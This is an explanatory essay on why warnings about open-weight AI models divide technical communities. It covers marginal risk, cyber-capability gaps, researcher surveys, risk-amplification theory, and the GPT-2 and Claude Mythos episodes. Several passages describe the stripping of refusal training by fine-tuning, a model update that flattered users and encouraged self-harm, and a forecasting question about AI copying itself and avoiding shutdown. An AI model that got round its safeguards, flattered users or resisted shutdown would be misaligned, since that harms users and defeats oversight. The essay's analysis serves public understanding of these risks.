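# Why warnings about open-weight AI models polarize instead of persuade

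## What are open-weight models, and what are people being warned about?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor or restrict their use or withdraw access. Meta's Llama and the Chinese model families DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Since 2019, some AI companies, safety researchers and officials have warned that publishing the weights of capable models could help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons. Many programmers, academics and companies have doubted the warning and often distrusted the people giving it.

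### What comes in the download

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to predict the text that comes next. The model converts its input text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, so the weights hold whatever the model has learned about chemistry or computer code. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading published weights costs almost nothing, though running the largest models still takes expensive hardware.

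Anyone who has the weights can also continue training the model on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might do this to adapt a general model to its doctors' notes, while someone else might do it to stop a model from refusing to help with a crime.

People often loosely call these models "open source". Open-source software comes with everything a programmer needs to rebuild it. For an AI model, that would include the training data and the code that produced the weights, and most developers withhold both. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the description of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. There are exceptions, such as a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland released with its weights, data and training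 code.

| Kind of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through an app or a programming interface, and sometimes paid fine-tuning | The weights, the data, the code, and control over who uses the model |
| Open-weight | The weights, usually with code for running them, and sometimes a license that limits use | Usually the training data and the training code |
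| Fully open source | Weights, data and code, with no limits on use | Nothing needed to rebuild the model |

### The warning, step by step

Warnings about open-weight models concern capabilities that do harm in the wrong hands, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer of a closed model filters requests and answers, and closes the accounts of people who abuse the service. These controls run on the developer's computers, outside the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filters out, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

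That leaves the protection inside the weights, chiefly refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples is enough. People who lack the skill to do this can download a model that someone else has modified. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so part of the warning describes something that has already happened.

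Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and can't be withdrawn in the same way. Hosting sites can delete a model from their pages, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

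The developer also cannot see how the model is used after release. A license may forbid some uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite a clause prohibiting it.

The argument is that if a model has a dangerous capability when its weights are released, anyone with the hardware can use that capability from then on, without safeguards or monitoring. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested one version of this danger in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users. The researchers gave those fixes to an open-weight model, which produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

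Two things weaken the argument. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power that, according to Tse and colleagues, the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, though one such group could strip a model's safeguards and pass it on. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, which makes the missing capabilities much harder to restore. Filtering seems to work for some areas of biology, but it is less clear that it can work for hacking, because the skills of attack and defense overlap so much.

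Specialists dispute very little of this chain. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, jointly produced the framework by Tse and colleagues, which acknowledges that release is irreversible and that outsiders can remove safeguards. Casper's co-authors include staff of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk. People disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous enough for the chain to matter, and about what would be lost by restricting it.

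### The case for openness

The clearest benefit of open-weight models is their lower price. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost per task for tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers benefit from the lower prices too, but so do university departments and small firms, and most users are more like them than like criminal gangs.

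Independence from suppliers may matter more to the people who build on these models. The provider of a closed model can change or retire it while a company is still relying on it. If the company has its own copy of a model, that copy stays the same unless the company changes it, and patient records or legal files can stay on the company's own machines. Mozilla gives the examples of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market.

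Open weights also make models easier to inspect. Some safety research, including work on what goes on inside a model, requires the weights, and AISI's own transparency team uses open-weight models for such research. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw.

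Help to defenders is the most contested benefit. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own network, adapt it, and use it without a competitor's permission. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They could both be right about different defenders. Even *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic to warn about one open-weight release, grants that the same abilities can help people secure their systems.

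The last argument is about power. If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Open weights give universities, smaller firms and poorer countries a share in that decision. This benefit is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence on the economic effect of advanced open-weight models, so they relied on studies of open-source software and open science.

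### Marginal risk

Much of the technical argument is about marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds beyond what existing tools, models and information already allow. Suppose a town library buys a manual on picking locks. If the bookshop across the street sells the same manual and free videos show the same tricks, the library's copy adds almost no marginal risk, even if the manual looks alarming. The marginal risk is large if the manual explains how to open a lock that nobody outside the factory could open before.

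The danger added by releasing an AI model is the danger with the release minus the danger without it. The second term is hard to estimate because it includes the danger from existing closed models, which depends on how well their safeguards hold. An equally capable open-weight model adds little danger if criminals can easily trick a closed model into helping them, but a great deal if they mostly fail. Two people can therefore read the same test scores and reach very different estimates of the added danger.

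Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide how much the danger has grown overall. If every release raised the danger by 5 percent, which a reviewer might accept, ten releases in a row would raise it by about 63 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. A fair test would also have to measure the model as an attacker could modify it, with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests, and note that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

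### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this second result weaker evidence. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

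AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities circulate without controls. Later measurements have not shown the gap closing. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag of the best open-weight model at six to seven months, using a different index, from the research group Epoch AI. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its July estimate had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as a closed model from June.

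Even if the gap between open and closed models remains steady, the models anyone can download keep getting stronger as closed models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to solve AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra then solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). If the lag stays the same, a comparable model will be downloadable in 2027.

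The gap in general ability is a little smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. All of these figures compare public releases, and companies may have had stronger models in private for some time.

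### Who is arguing

The developers of closed models, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to them and have issued some of the loudest recent warnings, although OpenAI has also published open weights. The developers of open-weight models include Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and Amazon in the United States, and Mistral in France. Hugging Face and Mozilla advocate open release as a principle. Safety researchers and nonprofits worry mostly about misuse that nobody can reverse, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls managing it "a shared international interest". National-security analysts have a narrower concern. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes advanced Chinese AI, much of it open-weight, as a growing threat to the United States. Government testers such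 as AISI and CAISI measure capabilities. All of these groups address the technical communities, meaning the machine-learning researchers, software developers and security specialists who build, study or use these models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February, citing possible misuse, and publishes it in November. |
| 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 for download in July. In October President Biden orders safety standards and reporting for developers of advanced AI. |
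| 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1 in July. In September California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, which Raschka places 130 days behind the closed frontier. President Trump rescinds Biden's order. |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and limits it to chosen defenders. |
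| July 2026 | AISI publishes its estimate of four to seven months. Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3 and then releases the weights. |
| August 2026 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of testing with security partners. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warns about open-weight models with strong cyber skills. |
| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes its own warning about GLM-5.3. Mozilla writes that Washington has debated a ban on open weights and declined it. |
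| November–December 2026 | Moonshot AI releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon those of Ergo on 1 December. |

Persuading someone in this debate could mean getting them to raise their estimate of the danger, which for most technical readers is an estimate of marginal risk. It could also mean getting them to accept a limit on release, from a short delay for testing to a ban on some models. An engineer who thinks the danger is slight may still accept a two-week delay as a minor precaution. Another who accepts the whole warning may refuse any legal limit because they distrust whoever would enforce it.

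## Has opinion on open-weight models really split into two camps?

In public, the argument over open weights looks two-sided. NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, from July 2026, argued that America's lead in AI will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any single frontier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a statement on open weights the same month. But the people who write such letters are a small and unusual part of the technical communities. Only surveys can show whether everyone else is divided in the same way, and there are surprisingly few.

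### What polarization can mean

People use "polarization" to mean three different things. The simplest is opinions moving apart. Suppose a hundred engineers rate the danger of releasing a capable model's weights from 0 to 10. In one year most of them answer between 4 and 6, and two years later half answer 1 and half answer 9. To show this kind of change, a researcher has to ask comparable people the same question on at least two dates. A single survey can show that a group is divided, but not that it has become more divided.

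Opinions can also line up with group membership, which political scientists call sorting. Suppose fifty of the hundred engineers are worried and fifty are not, and both views are equally common at companies that publish weights and at companies that don't. A few years later the split is still fifty-fifty, but nearly all the worried engineers work for closed labs and nearly all the others for open ones, so each engineer rarely meets a colleague who disagrees. To detect sorting, a survey has to record where people work, what they build with and perhaps how they vote, as well as what they think.

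Affective polarization is growing dislike between the sides, which can happen even when their opinions don't change. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards the other group from 0 to 100, and then asking again some years later.

### What researchers have told surveys

The best evidence on technical opinion comes from a survey by a team at University College London, which published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and a fuller analysis in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). According to the later paper, the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. The questionnaire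 was in English only, and people with strong views may have been more likely to fill it in.

Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The team deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have had downloadable weights in mind and others the full release of data and code. The statement also didn't mention models with known dangerous abilities. Agreement therefore shows a general preference for openness, but very little about how respondents estimate marginal risk.

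The same people also worried about misuse. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried them most about AI, the most common kind of answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent of 3,718 responses, compared with 3.4 percent for existential risk. Shown a list of possible harms, 59 percent picked an increase in cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). More than half of the sample favored open models, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 9 percent must have both favored open models and expected more cybercrime. The real overlap is probably much larger, but its size is unclear because the team compared worries by gender, employer and general optimism, not by views on openness. Two thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects. That view is in tension with open release,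 which ends the developer's control.

AI researchers seem to lean positive, with a large middle, though Tech Brew called them "split" in its headline. In the figures it reported, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent saw them as roughly equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, suggests an even larger middle. The biggest group, 40.9 percent, expected both high benefits and high risks, while 20.6 percent were simply positive and 9.5 percent were skeptical. Someone who expects both could support or oppose a particular release.

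Some evidence does suggest two camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on a survey of 111 AI experts, found that opinion clustered into people who see AI as a tool that humans can control and people who see it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Even so, 78 percent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters also concern AI in general, and a person in either one could favor or oppose open weights. For example, an engineer who sees AI as a controllable tool might still worry a good deal about criminals using it.

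Evidence that opinion sorts by employer is weak too. In the University College London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. But the gap on training data was small, with 47 percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers wanting companies to get explicit permission from creators. The category "industry" is also too broad for this question, since it groups employees of closed labs with those of companies that publish weights.

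There is almost no evidence on whether technical opinion has moved apart over time, so claims that it has polarized since 2019 are based on impressions. Researchers have repeated some surveys of the field, including a long-running series in which AI researchers forecast the technology's progress and the chance of human extinction. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared some answers from 524 machine-learning researchers with a survey from 2016. They also found a strong majority in favor of reviewing research for possible harms before publication, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has always opposed any limit. But no survey has turned up that asked technical communities the same question about open weights on two dates, nor has any poll of software developers on the subject. The best single snapshot dates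 from the summer of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 and well before the hacking results of 2026.

The evidence for growing dislike between the two camps is anecdotal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that the online debate over existential risk has begun to turn tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". But nobody seems to have measured how open-weight developers and safety researchers feel about each other, and name-calling on social media comes disproportionately from the people who post the most, so it may not represent either group.

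### What the public thinks

Polls of the American public lean the opposite way from the survey of researchers. In a September 2023 YouGov survey, voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models by two to one, according to *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter rules. Seven weeks later, Angert (2023) announced in *Research* that 75 percent of business professionals wanted large language models to be open, based on a survey from OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector. Each result suited its sponsor, but both could be accurate, because the polls covered different people in different countries, and one concerned "powerful" models while the other concerned language models in general.

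More recent American polls show little division by party, the first place one would look for two camps in the general public. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards and 8 percent chose no regulation, with users responsible for illegal uses. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on this question. The widest party gap on any measure was 11 points, over export controls. Age divided voters far more. Among those under 35, 41 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over.

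None of the measures in that survey concerns open weights directly. The closest is a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which about 86 percent wanted, but nobody can provide one for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The question named no mechanism, so voters may not have thought of that. The AI Policy Institute also recruited respondents from opt-in online panels and paired most policies with an opposing argument, so different wording might have produced different numbers.

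The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, and one of its researchers remarked on how little AI had divided the parties. The parties did differ on some questions. For example, 50 percent of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. The center asked another 1,320 people its core questions in June and July, and its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows the two rounds side by side, broken down by party, age and use of AI. Surveying programmers repeatedly in the same way, with a question about open weights, could show within a couple of years whether their opinions are moving apart.

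### What the disagreement is about

Even if most people hold views somewhere in the middle, those who argue in public disagree sharply. In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out where their arguments differ. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and writers, from April 2018 to March 2026.

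The researchers first extracted what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. They then split each argument into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and sorted the premises into five kinds: statements of present fact, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. People often leave premises unspoken, so the researchers also added any that an argument needed to make sense. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unspoken premise. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, each did this work separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, checked both results against the source and settled the final version.

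The researchers next paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. For existential risk this gave 9,182 pairs, and in 82 percent of them the two conclusions were inconsistent. In each of those pairs, they looked for contradictions between the premises and kept only the ones that did not follow from another disagreement.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, concluded that talk of catastrophe is overstated. He reasoned partly that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. He reasoned partly that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs, and that an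 existential mistake allows no second chance. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of helpful AI systems could recover from a disaster.

To see which kinds of premise cause the most disagreement, Koçak and colleagues compared the percentage of premises of each kind with the percentage of contradictions that concern that kind. If 39 percent of the premises in a debate are statements of fact, and people find facts as easy to agree on as other things, about 39 percent of the contradictions should concern facts. The table gives the figures for two of the debates. Definitions make up the small remainder.

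| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of contradictions | Existential risk: share of premises | Jobs: share of contradictions | Jobs: share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% | 48% | 19% |
| Present facts | 19% | 39% | 8% | 34% |
| Values | 11% | 17% | 7% | 16% |

So the speakers argued mostly about what will happen and what leads to what. They clashed over facts and values less often than one would expect from how often they mentioned them. The method can detect clashes over values. It includes value judgments that people take for granted and leave unspoken, and when the researchers applied it to AI companions, about a third of the contradictions concerned values.

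The findings also warrant caution because one host chose all the guests, many of whom were famous for their opinions. The study describes the reasons people gave, which may not be the reasons they hold. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check did not cover the later judgments about who contradicts whom.

The researchers did not study open weights separately, but the pattern seems to fit. Disagreements about a release are often about a forecast, such as how soon a downloadable model will be able to break into a hospital's network by itself, or about a cause, such as whether cheap models help attackers more than defenders. LeCun's premise that advances spread quickly is close to an argument for open release. Yampolskiy contrasted existential risk with cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes, which suggests that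 he and LeCun might disagree less about hacking than about extinction. They would probably still disagree widely about biological weapons.

### Eight weeks of argument

If the disagreement is about forecasts, patient discussion ought to shrink it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes an attempt from April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 specialists who were worried. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and two were specialists. The worried specialists were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by members of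 the effective altruism community, many of whom take this risk seriously.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. From start to finish, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those whose estimates changed did not attribute the change to the discussions.

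Each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain this well. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the record of intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct. When the question covered a thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, their risk estimates were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

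Each group also looked for short-term questions whose answers would change its mind. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could, for example, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that settling it would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them. Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that people watch their colleagues as well as the evidence.

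The study had very few participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common either view is. It also concerned a catastrophe decades away. Questions about open-weight models, such as whether a particular model can build a working attack and at what cost, are more immediate and easier to test. That should make agreement easier, though nobody appears to have run the same exercise on a model release.

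### Positions that fit neither camp

Some people accept much of the warning about open weights but fear concentrated power more. In the University College London survey, 3.9 percent of answers about the greatest worry were about the concentration of power, slightly more than the share about existential risk. One respondent wrote that AI "centralizes power in the hands of a few corporate actors". A researcher who thinks this way may agree that a downloadable model will help some criminals but worry more about who would hold the power if release stopped, so it would be a mistake to call them a skeptic about the danger.

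Specialists who work on the risks often acknowledge the same concern. Tse and colleagues begin their risk framework with the benefits of openness, including the spread of power beyond a few countries and labs. Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both proprietary and open-weight models. They say it is unclear how much danger open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and ask policymakers to stay open to evidence in both directions.

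Others want to decide case by case. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety and context of use rather than ideology or precedent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly suggests that when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

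People can still disagree about which abilities a scheme like this should count as dangerous, who should run the tests, and whether a developer must show that a release is safe or a regulator must show that it isn't. An engineer who shared LeCun's forecasts would set the threshold for danger high, and one who shared Yampolskiy's would set it low. Some developers already do a little of this testing voluntarily, as Z.ai did when it tested GLM-5.3 with security partners before release.

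## How does a warning grow or shrink as it travels?

Few of the people who argue about a model's release have tested the model. Most learn what it can do from a developer's announcement, a headline or a colleague's post, and whoever wrote it chose what to include. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a well-known account of how information about risk is passed along, called the social amplification of risk framework, to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor.

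One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation that escaped will probably never kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules and hardened opposition to nuclear power. People showed much less interest in radon gas in their homes, or in driving without a seat belt, despite good evidence of harm. The researchers called this muted response attenuation. Their term "amplification" covers both strengthening and weakening, as it does in the communications theory they borrowed it from.

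### From signal to ripple

The process starts with an event or a claim that produces signals, which are pieces of information about a danger. Most people have no direct experience of the danger, so the signals reach them through what the researchers called amplification stations. These include scientists who assess the risk, institutions that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, and friends and co-workers.

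The people at each station take in only some of the signals. They interpret those signals, often using mental shortcuts, judge how much the danger matters, and compare their interpretation with their peers'. Then they decide whether to live with the risk or act against it. If they pass the warning on, they write a new message, so the warning can change both when they interpret it and when they retell it.

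Selection can start with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was anxious about food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew that leaded gasoline also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about tainted food and water but not about the air.

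Kasperson and colleagues named four features of information that can make a risk seem larger:

- **Volume.** Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is accurate and balanced. They cited the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people may conclude that nobody understands the hazard.
- **Dramatization.** During the Three Mile Island accident, a report that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world.
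- **Symbols.** Some words bring images with them, as "nuclear" does with mushroom clouds.

People's responses then have effects of their own, such as lost sales, new regulations or distrust of officials. Others react to those effects, and the consequences spread. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25 percent, whoever had made it. These reactions can also change the physical danger. Protesters who block a road after a hazardous spill might cause another accident. When people play a risk down, measures that might have reduced it may never be taken.

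Experiments support part of this account. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which a message about a risk became shorter and less accurate as it passed along a chain of ten people. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a frightening topic or a less frightening one and had them pass it along similar chains. The messages became more negative with each retelling, especially on the frightening topic, and showing people the original information again did not undo this. Participants who already knew the subject were less affected, which may be one reason a warning can grow in the newspapers but not among engineers.

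### Dread, novelty and signal value

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who helped develop the framework, had already studied why some hazards frighten people more than others. *Perception of Risk*, his 1987 article in *Science*, described surveys in which people rated hazards on qualities such as controllability, familiarity and deadliness. Two factors explained most of the variation. Dread risk is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted strict regulation.

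When Slovic's team asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, but risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year.

Warnings about open-weight models contain much of what Slovic's respondents dreaded. They describe a release that cannot be reversed, an unseen attacker and, in the case of biological weapons, mass death. A reader without technical training may find this alarming before seeing any figures. An engineer who judges risk as Slovic's experts did will want to know how many more attacks the release would cause, and may regard the frightening parts as padding. This is an inference, since Slovic's experts assessed hazards professionally and did not build them.

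Slovic also argued that an event matters partly because of what it seems to predict, which he called its signal value. A small accident in a genetics laboratory can cause more widespread alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people think they understand trains, while the laboratory accident suggests that worse ones are on the way. Kasperson and colleagues listed other events that could send strong signals. When regulators say that a contaminant poses less risk than other everyday hazards, for example, people may conclude that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed.

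### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The company described this as an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

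OpenAI had expressed concern about one type of misuse of GPT-2, but much of the press described the model itself as dangerous. Many headlines left out OpenAI's uncertainty. *Wired* called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and other outlets used similar words.

Many researchers reacted with irritation or jokes. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Critics pointed out that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of a known design, and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Others objected that outsiders could not check the company's results or build defenses against a model they didn't have. Some researchers welcomed the attempt to start a discussion about when to withhold work, but the exaggerated headlines made that discussion harder.

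OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University also published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. They argued that others could reproduce it too, so withholding it protected nobody. The precaution had encouraged them to release a similar model early.

OpenAI published the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported tests by Cornell University researchers in which people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. Nine months of limited access had passed without visible harm, but that can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, or whether the delay helped anyone prepare. People who doubt AI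 warnings still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, which is a stronger conclusion than the record supports.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

The second warning, about hacking, came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so they could repair systems. It also warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to safety, and that the consequences could be severe. Mythos was a closed model, so the warning concerned open weights only through its prediction that these capabilities would spread.

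This time much of the press reported the restriction approvingly. Fortune (2026) wrote of a "dangerous new level" of ability and repeated a report that Anthropic had privately warned senior officials about large-scale attacks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* mentioned a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called Mythos "a world-class hacker" and praised Anthropic for withholding it. One likely reason for the difference from 2019 is that Anthropic could point to specific flaws that others could check, whereas OpenAI had mostly described what might go wrong.

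Kasperson and colleagues distinguished four kinds of meaning that a single message can carry. The table shows each kind in their example of a factory that pollutes the air and in the Mythos announcement as it reached the public.

| Kind of meaning | The factory | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The factory emits a measured amount of a pollutant each day | The model found thousands of serious flaws |
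| Inference | The pollutant threatens people's health | Attackers will soon have similar tools |
| Value | The amount is above the legal limit | Defenders should get access first |
| Symbol | "Big business" | "A world-class hacker" |

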